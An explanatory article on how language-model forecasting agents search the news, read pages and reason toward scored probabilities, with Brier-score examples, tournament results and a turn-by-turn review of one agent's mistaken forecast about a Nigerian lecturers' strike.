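# How language-model forecasting agents search, read and reason about questions in the news

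## What is a forecasting agent, and what kind of question does it answer?

A forecasting agent is a language model that can search for news, read pages and call other tools before it gives a probability for a future event. The event might be an election, a ceasefire, a court ruling or next month's price of petrol. Somebody writes the rules for deciding the outcome beforehand, the agent gives a probability such as 27%, and anyone can score it against the outcome after the deadline.

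The method comes from research on human forecasters. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting checkable predictions from political and economic experts, and in a 2005 book he showed that they did barely better than chance. His 2015 book with Dan Gardner described a small group, the "superforecasters", who did much better. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, tells this history and gives a reason for testing language models the same way. Like experts, the models are good at justifying themselves plausibly, and comparing their predictions with what happens provides an outside check.

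The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses "forecasting agent" more loosely, for any system in which a language model contributes to a scored prediction. The narrower sense, in which the model has tools, suits questions in the news better because a model's training data usually ends before the news in question begins.

### The parts of a question

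Here is an invented example, about two invented countries.

| Part | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Title | Will a ceasefire between Ardania and Velmark be in force before 1 December 2026? |
| Background | The two countries have fought along their border since August. They announced a truce on 3 September; it began on 12 September and collapsed two days later. Negotiators met in Geneva on 7 November. |
| Resolution criteria | Yes if a ceasefire that both governments have publicly accepted takes effect within the window, according to at least two of Reuters, AP and AFP. Pauses planned to last under 72 hours do not count, nor do truces limited to one town. Otherwise No. |
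| Window | 10 to 30 November 2026, UTC |
| Forecast date | 14 November 2026 |

The resolution criteria, not the title, decide the answer, and they contain details nobody could guess from the title, such as the 72-hour rule. The background dates from the day the question opened, so it is four days old by the forecast date, and a war can change a lot in that time. The window is the period in which the event must happen to count. The forecast date determines how much of the window is left (a little over two weeks here) and limits the evidence to what was public by then.

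Xu and colleagues write the probability that the agent estimates as P(Z = 1 | I_t), where Z is 1 if the question resolves Yes and I_t is the information available before the decision time t. The decision time must come before the resolution date.

If the two governments announce on 26 November that a ceasefire will begin at noon on 2 December, the question resolves No if its title and criteria require a ceasefire to be "in force" by the end of the month, but Yes if they only require one to be "announced". A forecaster on 14 November might put 45% on an announcement by the end of the month, and 60% on the ceasefire starting by then if one is announced. The September truce took nine days to start, so 60% may be too high. With these estimates, the forecast for "announced" is 45%, and the forecast for "in force" is 0.45 × 0.60 = 27%. An agent that confuses the two will be off by 18 points even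 if it makes no mistake about the war.

Small words in a question can also change its answer. A ceasefire that starts on 18 November and collapses on 22 November would count as "in force before 1 December" but not as "in force on 1 December".

The answers to real questions depend on the same kind of detail. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments for automated forecasters, or bots. One question in its spring 2026 tournament was whether OpenAI would file an initial S-1, the document that registers a US share sale, before 15 March. Reports that the company was preparing to list its shares would not have been enough for a Yes. Another question was whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026. It resolved Yes, but a designation that began in March and ended in April would have meant No.

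Both are time-bounded yes-or-no questions, the main kind discussed from here on. Such questions made up 56% of that tournament. Another 31% required a number, and the remaining 13% were multiple choice.

### Memory, pipeline, loop

The simplest way to get a forecast is to give a language model the question and no tools, so that it answers from its training data alone. If that data ends in June, it contains nothing about the war between Ardania and Velmark, though the model can still give a base rate, meaning how often similar border wars have paused within three weeks. Adding the background paragraph will improve the forecast a bit, but the model still can't find out what happened in Geneva after the question opened.

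A fixed retrieve-then-answer pipeline gives the model one round of news before it answers. The in-house bots that Metaculus runs as a baseline mostly work this way. A program searches the internet and pastes a summary of the news into a prompt of about 30 lines, along with the question's title, background, resolution criteria, fine print and today's date. Before answering, the model has to write down the time left until the outcome is known, the outcome if nothing changes, a scenario that ends in No and a scenario that ends in Yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. The program runs the same prompt five times and submits an aggregate of the forecasts.

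In this design, all the searching happens before the model starts to reason. If the news summary mentions a draft agreement but leaves out its start date, the model has to guess that date, which determines whether the agreement is in force or only announced.

An agent can go and look. Most agents do this with some version of the ReAct loop (the name joins "reason" and "act"), in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and reasons again. Xu and colleagues write the loop as a few repeated operations:

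1. The starting state s₀ contains the question and whatever information the agent has at the outset.
2. At step k the model chooses an action a_k in light of the current state s_k. The action may be a search, a page to open, a calculation, a note to keep, or the decision to stop.
3. The surrounding program executes the action and returns an observation o_k.
4. The program combines the old state, the action and the observation into a new state, s_{k+1}, and the cycle repeats.
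5. When the model stops, a final readout turns the last state into a probability.

On the ceasefire question, a first search might return a report that Velmark's government has accepted a draft and that Ardania's parliament still has to vote, so the agent next looks for the date of the vote. A second search shows that the vote is on 27 November, three days before the window closes, which gives the agent good reason to lower the probability from 60%. Nobody could have written the second query in advance, because it depends on what the first search returned.

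The agent's trace is the full record of such a run, including every thought, query and page. The rationale is only the part of the trace that briefly justifies the final number. The scaffold is the program that sets the prompts, tools, budget and order of work.

These designs overlap. Xu and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, so they see a model that answers from memory as the same loop with one step and one permitted action, giving the forecast. Strong tournament entrants often combine designs. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 bot tournament, runs several research processes in parallel, some of them deep-research agents themselves, and takes screenshots of the web pages that will be used to resolve the question.

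More agency doesn't guarantee a better forecast, and tournament results don't clearly show how much it helps. In Metaculus's tournaments, the best fixed-prompt baseline bot placed 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Scaffolds had clearly improved by then, but most of the top bots whose makers answered a survey also ran GPT-5.4, while the best baseline ran the older GPT-5.1, so the drop can't be attributed to scaffolds alone.

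### Scoring a probability

The usual score for yes/no questions is the Brier score. If p is the forecast, between 0 and 1, and o is the outcome, 1 for Yes and 0 for No, then the score on one question is (p − o)². A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower scores are better.

The 27% forecast scores 0.27² = 0.073 if no ceasefire takes effect and 0.73² = 0.533 if one does. The agent that misread "in force" as "announced" and gave 45% scores 0.203 on a No and 0.303 on a Yes. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time, and a 95% forecast for something that doesn't happen scores 0.903.

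Forecasters can't improve their expected score by stating a probability they don't believe. Someone who believes 27% expects a score of 0.197 from stating 27%, about 0.226 from stating 10%, and about 0.230 from stating 45%, where lower is better. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. The property holds only on average, so the 45% forecast based on a misreading still scores better than the careful 27% forecast whenever the ceasefire arrives in time. A single question is therefore very little evidence of a forecaster's skill.

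For questions with several options there is a second version of the score, which adds up the squared errors over all the options. One of the spring 2026 questions at Metaculus was where March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record, with four options: first, second or third, fourth to tenth, or lower. The answer was second or third. Suppose a forecaster had given the four options 20%, 50%, 25% and 5%. The summed score is

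0.20² + (0.50 − 1)² + 0.25² + 0.05² = 0.355.

If the question had been "Will March 2026 rank second or third?", the same forecaster with the same belief would have answered 50% and scored 0.25. If a researcher treated that yes/no question as one with two options and summed the score over both, the same belief would get a third score, 0.50.

The Brier score for a forecaster who knows nothing also depends on the formula and the number of options. Equal probabilities on every option give 0.25 under the yes/no formula, 0.50 when summed over two options and 0.75 when summed over four, so a score of 0.30 is worse than a coin toss in one paper and quite good in another. Questions also differ in difficulty, even when the formula is the same. Harford contrasts an easy question, whether Scotland will declare independence by the end of the month, with a harder one, whether Vladimir Putin will be Russia's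 president at the end of 2030. Brier scores are therefore only safe to compare within one study, on one set of questions.

A Brier score also mixes two abilities. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match what happens: of all the events given 30%, about 30% should occur. Refinement is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. (Statisticians often call it resolution, which is confusing in a field where questions also "resolve".)

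A forecaster who always gives the base rate illustrates the difference. Suppose three forecasters face 100 questions, of which 30 resolve Yes, roughly matching the main feed of Metaculus, where about 70% of questions resolve No.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always states the base rate | 30% on all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
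| Separates the questions, well calibrated | 50% on 50 questions, of which 25 happen; 10% on the other 50, of which 5 happen | 0 | 0.040 | 0.170 |
| Separates them equally well, overconfident | 80% and 2% on the same two groups | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.218 |

Calibration error here is the squared gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency, averaged over the questions. Refinement is the squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall 30%, averaged the same way. The Brier score equals calibration error minus refinement plus 0.21, which comes from the base rate.

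The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it gives every question the same answer. The third has some ability to tell which events will happen, but it has the worst score in the table because its overconfidence hurts its score more than that ability helps. An agent can do a lot of good research and still score badly for the same reason.

### Live questions and pastcasting

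The most trustworthy test uses live questions, where the agent forecasts an event that hasn't happened yet and the researchers wait for the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, uses such questions. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites ("market questions"), and a program generates the rest from data series such as share prices and conflict records ("dataset questions"). Epoch AI notes that models can't have seen the outcomes in training, because nobody knows them yet.

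This kind of testing is slow. A new system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard only after 50 days, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). Researchers also cannot alter an agent and rerun it on the same week's news as it stood at the time.

Pastcasting avoids both problems. The researcher takes a question that has already resolved, sets the forecast date in the past and shows the agent only the information available then. Researchers can run thousands of questions in a day and test two versions of an agent on identical evidence. The weakness is leakage, which occurs when later information reaches the agent through a search result or its training data.

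### How good the agents are in late 2026

FutureEval, Metaculus's tournament series, compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of professional forecasters ("Pros") chosen for their track records. On a question that resolves Yes, the bots' score is 100 × ln(bot probability ÷ Pro probability). A score of zero is a tie, and an average of −20 means the bots typically gave about 18% less probability to what actually happened than the Pros did.

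| Season | Bots against Pros | 95% interval or p-value | Pros significantly ahead? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 | No |

The last row comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which also reports that four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot.

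In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were ahead on ForecastBench and that GPT-4.5 was the best model. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and several systems (p = 0.41 for the leader, from the startup Cassi AI). But the superforecasters answered different questions, in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, adds that nobody has checked whether the top systems simply reuse market prices. FutureEval offers a cleaner comparison because its human and AI teams answer the same questions in the same weeks.

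According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), an AI has also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The tournament is open to humans and bots. De Neufville, who wrote *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) while a bot led the summer Cup, considers such results closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

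These are mostly specialised systems. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude trail them by about six months. De Neufville, who works with the forecasting company Preseen, says that agents still can't open some web pages that people can read, sometimes misapply probability or trust their own reasoning too much, and miss connections that other forecasters make. He notes that human forecasters have the same problems, apart from the one with web pages.

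## How does the agent decide what to search for and what to read?

An agent has to work out what would settle the question, write search queries for it, pick a few pages from the results and decide when it has read enough. An early fixed pipeline shows most of these steps in their simplest form.

### The fixed pipeline of 2024

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built a system that ran the same steps for every question:

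1. A language model wrote search queries from the question and its background. These turned out to be too obvious, so the researchers also had the model split the question into sub-questions and write a query for each. For an election, the plain queries looked for polls, while the sub-questions also covered campaign finances, economic indicators and geopolitical events.
2. The program sent the queries to two news services, NewsCatcher and Google News, and collected articles published between the day the question opened and the forecast date.
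3. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated each article's relevance from 1 to 6, and the program dropped those with low ratings. The model saw only the title and the first 250 words, which saved 70% of the cost of this step.
4. GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the remaining articles, and the program pasted the best summaries into a prompt in order of relevance.
5. Language models reasoned in writing from this prompt and produced several forecasts. The program combined them with a trimmed mean, an average that limits the influence of extreme values.

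On 914 test questions from June 2023 or later, the system had a Brier score of 0.179. GPT-4 without news scored 0.208, and the human crowd scored 0.149. Retrieval, fine-tuning and averaging together therefore closed about half of the gap between GPT-4 and the crowd.

The model wrote all its queries before it had seen a single article, so nothing it read could lead to another search.

### When the model chooses its next query

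*One Shot Is Not Enough*, written by the maker of a bot in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, uses one forecast to show why it matters how an agent searches. The bot had to predict whether the US Supreme Court would agree to hear at least 10 new cases between 24 February and 1 May. It ran all its queries at once and found the court's yearly total, about 65 to 75 cases. It spread these evenly over 40 working weeks, expected 15 to 18 new cases in the nine and a half weeks available, and gave a probability of 76.4%.

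The court takes on cases seasonally, and anyone who opened a few of the PDFs it publishes, one per term, would have seen the pattern. The bot's maker thinks 10 to 15% would have been a good forecast. Two weeks before the deadline, the court had taken three cases.

The bot couldn't follow a link or open a PDF. Giving it a PDF reader and other tools didn't help enough, because it still had only one round to use them. In the new design, a planning step lists the most important uncertainties (U1, U2 and so on) and the research steps that address them. An agent then works through the plan in a ReAct loop, and may depart from it when it learns something new. The maker had also tried asking for key drivers, base rates and contrarian views in the same planning step, but found that each part got worse as the list grew.

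Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a similar change in a system from the investment firm Bridgewater. They write a run as

q → E₁ → E₂ → … → Eₙ → p,

where q is the question, each E is a batch of evidence and p is the forecast. Each query can depend on all the evidence before it. Several agents research the question separately, and their searches can end up in quite different places. A supervisor model then reads their reasoning, looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them, often to find a base rate or check a fact that one agent asserted.

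### Search, read, run code

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train an agent that uses the open model GLM-4.5-Air. Their paper, *ALPHABET*, includes the agent's complete interface, which has three tools.

| Tool | What it returns | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `search(query, top_k=5)` | The five most relevant articles, or more if the agent asks for more. Each comes with an ID, title, web address, date, relevance score and a snippet of about 280 characters | Only articles dated on or before the forecast date |
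| `scrape(article_id)` | The text of one article | Cut off at 8,000 tokens; only accepts IDs from the agent's own earlier searches |
| `python(code)` | Whatever the code prints, plus any error | 10 seconds, 4 GiB of memory, no internet, nothing saved between calls |

The search tool compares the meaning of the query with that of 18.8 million stored news articles and returns the closest matches. The collection contains only news in English, so an agent won't find a court's own PDF or a report that appeared only in Portuguese.

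A snippet of 280 characters is about 45 words, so the agent usually has to decide whether to open an article based on its headline and a sentence or two. The 2024 pipeline gave its rating model several times as much of each article, but the agent can open an article to read more.

### From the criteria to the page

Ye and colleagues also print the strategy prompt they give the agent. The agent must first identify the exact event, the source that will decide the question and the time left. It must then set a rough base rate before reading about the particular case, so that a vivid story doesn't dominate the forecast.

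The agent then splits the question into the few sub-questions that would change its estimate most. For the invented ceasefire between Ardania and Velmark, these might be:

- Have both governments publicly accepted a text?
- On what date would the ceasefire take effect?
- Does a parliament or a court have to approve it first?
- Is the planned pause longer than 72 hours and wider than one town?

Ordinary coverage of the war is sure to include the answer to only the first question. The others come from the resolution criteria, and an agent that skimmed the criteria would probably not search for the answers.

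The prompt recommends using names, dates and exact phrases in queries, starting with the most distinctive clue. "Ardania Velmark war" would return general coverage, while "Ardania parliament ceasefire vote" might return the date of the vote. If the criteria name a source, such as Reuters, the query should include it. After a failed search, the agent should try synonyms or another angle and never repeat the same query.

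The prompt encourages the agent to open any article whose snippet looks decisive or nearly so, because the deciding detail is usually in the full text. Suppose a snippet reports that Velmark has accepted the draft. The full article might add that the ceasefire begins five days after Ardania's parliament approves it. If parliament votes on 27 November, the ceasefire starts on 2 December, two days too late. The agent should then confirm the five-day rule in a second article, since almost the whole forecast depends on it.

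Code helps with date arithmetic, which language models often get wrong in prose. It also leads to new searches, because the agent must first find the numbers to use in a calculation.

As it reads, the agent writes notes on what each page contributes, and later steps build on these notes. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) includes a trace in which Claude Opus 4.6 made a serious error in a note. The question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers would declare a strike of at least a week that began between 15 October and 31 December 2025. They had already begun a two-week strike on 13 October. In one note, the agent placed that strike inside the window and concluded that the question had already resolved Yes. Two turns later, it noticed that 13 October was too early and began searching for signs of a second strike.

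### How much work one run involves

Liptay and colleagues tested agents built on four models: Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. The questions dated from October 2025. The agents had up to 10 rounds, and could run several searches and page reads in parallel in each. A typical run looked like this:

| Measure | Typical amount |
| --- | --- |
| Tool calls | 10–20 |
| Search snippets seen | 50–300 |
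| Pages read in full | 5–20 |
| Tokens processed, input and output | 80,000–200,000 |
| Time | 5–6 minutes |
| Cost | $0.14 (Grok 4.20) to $0.55 (Opus 4.6) |

Each question had an archive of about 10,100 web pages, so even a thorough agent read only about one page in 500 in full. Papers rarely report such figures. Xu and colleagues cite an audit of benchmark papers, which found that none of the eight papers that tested agents reported the cost of running them.

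The rebuilt tournament bot's research for one question can reach 25,000 words, even after the program has summarised each article. Sending all of it to each of the bot's ten forecasting models would be too expensive, so another model first condenses it into a short brief.

### When to stop

At each turn, the agents in *TimeSeek* (2026) choose between another search and a final forecast. Ideally they would stop once another search was no longer worth its cost. *SearchHorizonBench* (2026) defines the value of further search, for questions with a correct answer, as

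Δ(x) = p_S(x) − p_T(x).

Here x is everything the agent has seen so far, p_S is its chance of answering correctly if it may search further, and p_T is its chance if it must answer from what it already has.

The same idea applies to probability forecasts. A well-calibrated forecaster who states a probability p expects a Brier score of p(1 − p). Suppose the ceasefire agent's forecast is 27%, and one search would reveal when parliament will vote. Finding that the vote is early would raise the forecast to 45%, and finding that it is late would lower it to 9%. The agent assigns equal probability to the two results.

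- Expected score without the search: 0.27 × 0.73 = 0.197
- Expected score with it: the average of 0.45 × 0.55 and 0.09 × 0.91, which is 0.165

The search would move the forecast by 18 points, so its expected gain is 0.18 squared, or about 0.032. In general, the expected gain equals the variance of the forecast after the search. A search that would move the forecast by only 2 points either way has an expected gain of 0.0004, so an agent should give much higher priority to the few facts that could change its forecast than to another article confirming what it knows.

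Actual stopping rules are much cruder. The rebuilt tournament bot stops when it has addressed its original list of uncertainties or run out of steps. Ye and colleagues' prompt requires the agent to commit to a forecast but gives no rule for when to do so. Budgets also vary widely. Liptay and colleagues allowed 10 rounds, while *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a test environment that replays dated news, allows 120 rounds and 400 tool calls per forecast.

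A large search budget can do harm if the agent treats it as a target. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that agents rarely stop searching even after judging the results useless. When the researchers doubled the budget, agents that knew their limit answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth, made roughly twice as many calls to a failing source, and succeeded no more often. The models were small (7 to 8 billion parameters), and the tasks weren't forecasts. The larger GLM-4.5-Air, before any forecasting training, averaged 12.4 tool calls per forecast out of a permitted 200. It clearly doesn't search until its budget runs out, but it may still stop too early or too late.

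### Does repeated search improve the forecast?

Alur and colleagues report that letting the model choose its own queries produced far better results than the fixed search in earlier systems, such as that of Halawi and colleagues. Letting the model choose wasn't enough by itself to match superforecasters, because single runs were unstable. A run might miss a key fact or rely on a wrong base rate, so the system also has to combine several runs.

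*FutureSim* (2026), which replays world events to agents in order, also found that repeated search matters. In a test with GPT-5.5, an agent limited to a single retrieval query had a strongly negative Brier skill score, meaning that it did much worse than the baseline forecast. The tournament bot's median score against other forecasters rose by more than 70% after its maker introduced repeated search. But the questions before and after the change were different, and the maker is unsure whether the bot now forecasts better.

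By contrast, *The Power of Simplicity in LLM-Based Event Forecasting* (Zhang, Abbood and colleagues, 2025) found that a fixed pipeline that looked up data once did as well as a ReAct agent or better when both used GPT-4o-mini. The pipeline's token cost was about 10% of the agent's. The pipeline could also beat the agent with the three other models tested: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3-70B and Mistral-7B.

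The task was to predict which types of event, from a standard list of codes, would occur between two countries on a given day. The measure was the F1 score, which rewards predicting events that occur and penalises predicting events that don't. For forecasts one day ahead, the GPT-4o-mini agent scored 38.5 and the best fixed version scored 43.8. With Llama-3-70B, the scores were 41.8 and 47.1.

The agent's reasoning was part of the problem. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the data the agent had collected, once with the agent's written thoughts and once without. On the more detailed event codes, it scored 27.3 with the thoughts and 30.8 without. Llama-3-70B handled its own thoughts much better.

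This is decent evidence against running a ReAct loop with a small model from 2024 on that task, but much weaker evidence about current agents and questions in the news. The models gave no probabilities, and the researchers had already decided which data the fixed pipeline should fetch, mainly records of past events between the two countries. GPT-4o-mini scored 14.1 when the pipeline fetched only news headlines. A single lookup works well if somebody knows in advance what to look up, but for the Supreme Court question, the bot's maker found that out only afterwards.

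*RAP* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a newer test that includes stronger models, had agents search 356,357 dated papers on AI and machine learning. Some questions asked whether a line of research had gained or lost share within its field over the last half-year, or which of several lines had gained most. Others asked the same about the next half-year. In the fixed version, a program prepared 20 queries from the names of the field and the research lines. The table shows the percentage of questions GPT-6 Sol answered correctly.

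| | Past: gain or loss | Past: largest gain | Future: gain or loss | Future: largest gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guess | 50.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| No search | 52.3 | 39.6 | 53.1 | 37.9 |
| Fixed queries | 69.8 | 58.4 | 51.5 | 33.3 |
| Agent's own queries | 72.6 | 56.7 | 52.7 | 34.7 |

Both kinds of search helped a great deal with questions about the past but did not help with questions about the future. Letting the agent choose its own queries made little difference in either case. Half-yearly shifts in research topics may be nearly impossible to predict from the papers, in which case no search could have helped much. Searching is often more useful for news questions, since a single article can give the date of an upcoming vote.

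These results suggest that repeated search works better for current models on news questions, where a useful second query often depends on what the first one returned. They do not establish how much better it is than a well-designed fixed search.

### Searches narrow to recent material

Wu and colleagues also recorded how the agents' searches changed with the task. On the gain-or-loss questions, papers from the last six months made up 50.9% of GPT-6 Sol's search results when it looked back and 70.1% when it had to forecast. It also made fewer tool calls when forecasting, 11.9 on average against 16.6. Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and gpt-oss-120b changed in the same direction. The share of recent papers rose most for gpt-oss-120b, from 29.8% to 72.3%. Each model had the same search tool and cut-off date for both tasks.

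It makes some sense for an agent to favor recent news when forecasting, because a forecaster needs to know where things stand now. A question about the change between two past half-years instead requires papers from both. But older material often contains the base rate. An agent that reads only this month's news about the Supreme Court won't learn how many cases the Court usually takes in March and April.

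To check whether the wider searches would have produced better forecasts, Wu and colleagues gave each model the search history from the backward-looking task and asked it the forecasting question. Accuracy fell for GPT-6 Sol, Qwen and DeepSeek, and rose for gpt-oss-120b on the questions where it gave valid answers. Older papers alone therefore did not reliably improve accuracy, at least when the model had collected them for a different purpose.

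### Causes the agent hasn't thought of

The typical failure of agentic search is that the agent doesn't search for causes it hasn't thought of. A search engine returns pages that match the query, and the agent bases the query on what it already understands about the question. In one run, the Opus 4.6 agent made 17 searches about a Brazilian environmental bill, mostly on bill numbers and procedure, and none of them mentioned COP30, the climate summit Brazil was about to host.

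Suppose that Velmark is nearly bankrupt, and that a foreign lender will release a loan on 25 November only if the fighting has stopped. That would be a strong reason to expect a ceasefire in time. But the story might run in the business pages under a headline about bond prices, and a search for "Ardania Velmark ceasefire talks" may never return it. Ten more queries about the talks may miss it too, because they would return more articles about the talks.

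The agent also gets no warning that anything is missing. It stops searching because every further search it can come up with looks unlikely to change the forecast. It is right about those searches, but it hasn't thought of the query about the loan, which would have been useful.

A language model may already contain relevant knowledge, such as that the Supreme Court's work is seasonal or that indebted governments give in to their lenders, but not use it to answer the question. The tournament bot's maker sees this as the main reason to search repeatedly, because each page is another chance to prompt the model to use that knowledge. Whether a page does so is still a matter of luck.

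Running several agents separately makes it more likely that one will find the loan. The supervisor in Alur and colleagues' system can then investigate why that agent's forecast differs from the rest. If every agent misses the loan, their forecasts may agree, and the supervisor will have no disagreement to investigate. This risk is greater for the rebuilt tournament bot, because its ten forecasting models all read the same brief. They disagreed enough to trigger the bot's supervisor on 21% of questions before the change and 6% after it, and the bot's maker worries that the shared research is pushing them towards the same conclusion.

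## What does one complete trace look like?

Nigeria's university lecturers went on strike on 13 October 2025. Their union, the Academic Staff Union of Universities (ASUU), had called a two-week "warning strike" over pay and funding, and its president was threatening a longer one. A Claude Opus 4.6 agent researched whether a second strike would follow and put the probability at 72%, but no second strike happened.

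Liptay and colleagues publish the trace of this run, along with one about a Brazilian environmental bill. Both come from an expert review of the agent's worst forecasts, so they show how a run can go wrong but not how often this happens. The agent could search a frozen collection of web pages and was given a very plain prompt to research the question, write a brief rationale and give a probability between 0 and 100.

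### The question about the strike

The question was whether the union would declare a strike of at least a week between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The strike had to be nationwide, the union's national leadership had to declare it, and it had to last 168 hours without a break. The criteria excluded any strike that began before 15 October and continued into the window, so the one already under way didn't count, and the question could resolve Yes only if the union started another.

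### The parts of a trace

*AgentIR* (2026), a paper on search tools for research agents, divides each turn of the ReAct loop into reasoning, an action and the tool's output. A slightly finer division is helpful for reading a forecasting trace.

| Part | What it is | Example from the ASUU run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thought | Reasoning about what the agent knows and what it should do next | The current strike began too early, so look for signs of a new one |
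| Tool call | A search query or a request to open a page | "ASUU NEC meeting October 21 2025 indefinite strike decision" |
| Observation | What the tool returns, such as a list of results or the text of a page | The text of a newspaper article about that meeting |
| Interim summary | The agent's notes on a page, which later steps build on | Many local branches have voted to continue the strike |
| Rationale | The justification that accompanies the final probability | The case for 72% |

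The published trace labels both thoughts and interim summaries as "thought", but they are easy to tell apart. The agent opened seven pages, and seven of its turns are each mainly notes on one article.

The published version omits the observations, so readers can see every query and the title of every page the agent opened, but not the search results or the articles. This makes some of the agent's claims hard to trace. For example, its rationale mentions a "no work, no pay" policy and mediation by the Senate, neither of which appears in any earlier turn. These details may have come from a search snippet or from training.

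### The strike run, turn by turn

| Turn | Part | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Thought | Restates the rules, including the exclusion of strikes that began before 15 October |
| 2 | Tool calls | Three broad searches for news of the strike |
| 3 | Tool calls | Two searches on what will follow the warning strike; opens three articles |
| 4 | Interim summary | The union reports progress in its talks with the government |
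| 5 | Interim summary | There is progress on five of seven demands. The agent concludes that the question has already resolved Yes |
| 6 | Interim summary | The strike began at midnight on 13 October, and an indefinite strike will not follow automatically |
| 7 | Thought, tool calls | Notices that 13 October is too early; three searches on the union's next step; opens three more articles |
| 8 | Interim summary | The union has rejected a government offer |
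| 9 | Interim summary | The union's president explains what will happen after the two weeks |
| 10 | Interim summary | The Nigeria Labour Congress, a trade union federation, has given the government four weeks to meet ASUU's demands |
| 11 | Tool calls | Opens an article on a meeting of the union's national council; two searches for the council's decision |
| 12 | Interim summary | Branches voted on 20 October, and many want to continue the strike |
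| 13 | Rationale | 72% |

In total, the agent ran ten searches and read seven pages. It called tools in only four turns, though it was allowed ten.

The mistake in turn 5 is strange because the agent had stated the rule correctly in turn 1. While summarising an article about the strike entering its seventh day, it seems to have matched the seven days in the article to the seven days in the criteria. It then asserted that the strike had begun within the window. It also got the duration wrong, since a strike in its seventh day hasn't yet lasted 168 hours.

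The next summary repeated the start date, and in turn 7 the agent compared the date with the rule and dropped its conclusion. Its actual forecast of 72% had a Brier score of 0.518. If it had stopped at turn 5 and answered 99%, it would have had a much worse score of 0.980.

### Where the 72% went wrong

The lasting damage came later, between turns 9 and 13. In turn 9, the agent recorded that the union's president, Chris Piwuna, had told reporters the union would meet again after the two weeks and would take a different kind of action if the government had failed to address its demands by then. The agent also recorded his statement that this next phase, if the union began it, "will be total and there will be no going back".

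By turn 13, only the last of these is left. In its rationale, the agent describes a planned sequence of ultimatum, warning strike and indefinite strike, and quotes "no going back" in support. It no longer mentions the meeting at which the union would decide or the condition about the government's response, so it presents a conditional threat almost as a schedule.

Liptay and colleagues put most weight on Piwuna's original wording, "we will meet after the expiration to decide when to begin", which they read as an explicit hedge. But "when" literally leaves only the date open, so the condition the agent wrote in its notes seems a clearer reason for doubt.

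A smaller change happened between turns 12 and 13. According to the summary, the branches had voted on whether to suspend or continue the current strike, and many supported continuing. In the rationale, they are voting to "continue/escalate". The current strike couldn't count, so if the council had only extended it, the question might well have resolved No. The agent never considered this possibility.

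The agent also claimed that ASUU's record "strongly favors escalation", because most recent warning strikes had led to indefinite ones. The share of warning strikes that escalate was probably the most useful base rate for the question, but the agent didn't use any of its ten queries to check how earlier ones had ended. The trace contains only a general remark on the subject in turn 8 and, in the rationale, a mention of a 2022 strike that lasted about eight months.

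Finally, the agent was unlucky with the date. The latest evidence it cites is from 21 October, when the council was meeting. It searched for the council's decision in turn 11 and found none. On 22 October, the council suspended the strike and gave the government one month. The union later denied rumours of an indefinite strike from 21 November, and on 23 December the two sides signed an agreement that included a 40% pay rise.

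No forecaster could have read the decision on 21 October, but anyone who remembered the planned meeting would have known that much depended on a vote nobody had reported yet.

### Why the stronger forecaster gave 30%

The same researchers built a stronger forecaster, which combines several runs and other techniques. It gave 30%, for these reasons:

- The talks had produced progress on five of the seven demands.
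- ASUU usually gives the government several weeks after suspending a warning strike.
- The labour federation's four-week ultimatum gave the union a way to wait without losing face.
- Nigerian universities traditionally close for Christmas.

The Opus agent considered the progress and the ultimatum, but used them differently. It counted the ultimatum as a reason to expect a strike. It listed the progress as a reason against one, but argued that the demands went back to 2009 and that a full resolution within weeks was unlikely. That test was too strict, because for a No the talks only had to go well enough for the union to hold off until the new year.

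The waiting period and the Christmas closure shorten the window for a new strike. The agent called the roughly ten weeks left "a very long period" with several opportunities for a strike. But if the warning strike ends on 27 October, the union then waits four weeks, and the universities close around 20 December, there are less than four weeks in which a new strike is likely to begin.

The question resolved No, so the Brier scores are:

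- Opus 4.6 agent: (0.72 − 0)² = 0.518
- Stronger forecaster: (0.30 − 0)² = 0.090

When the researchers ran the Opus agent again, it gave 75%, which scores 0.563.

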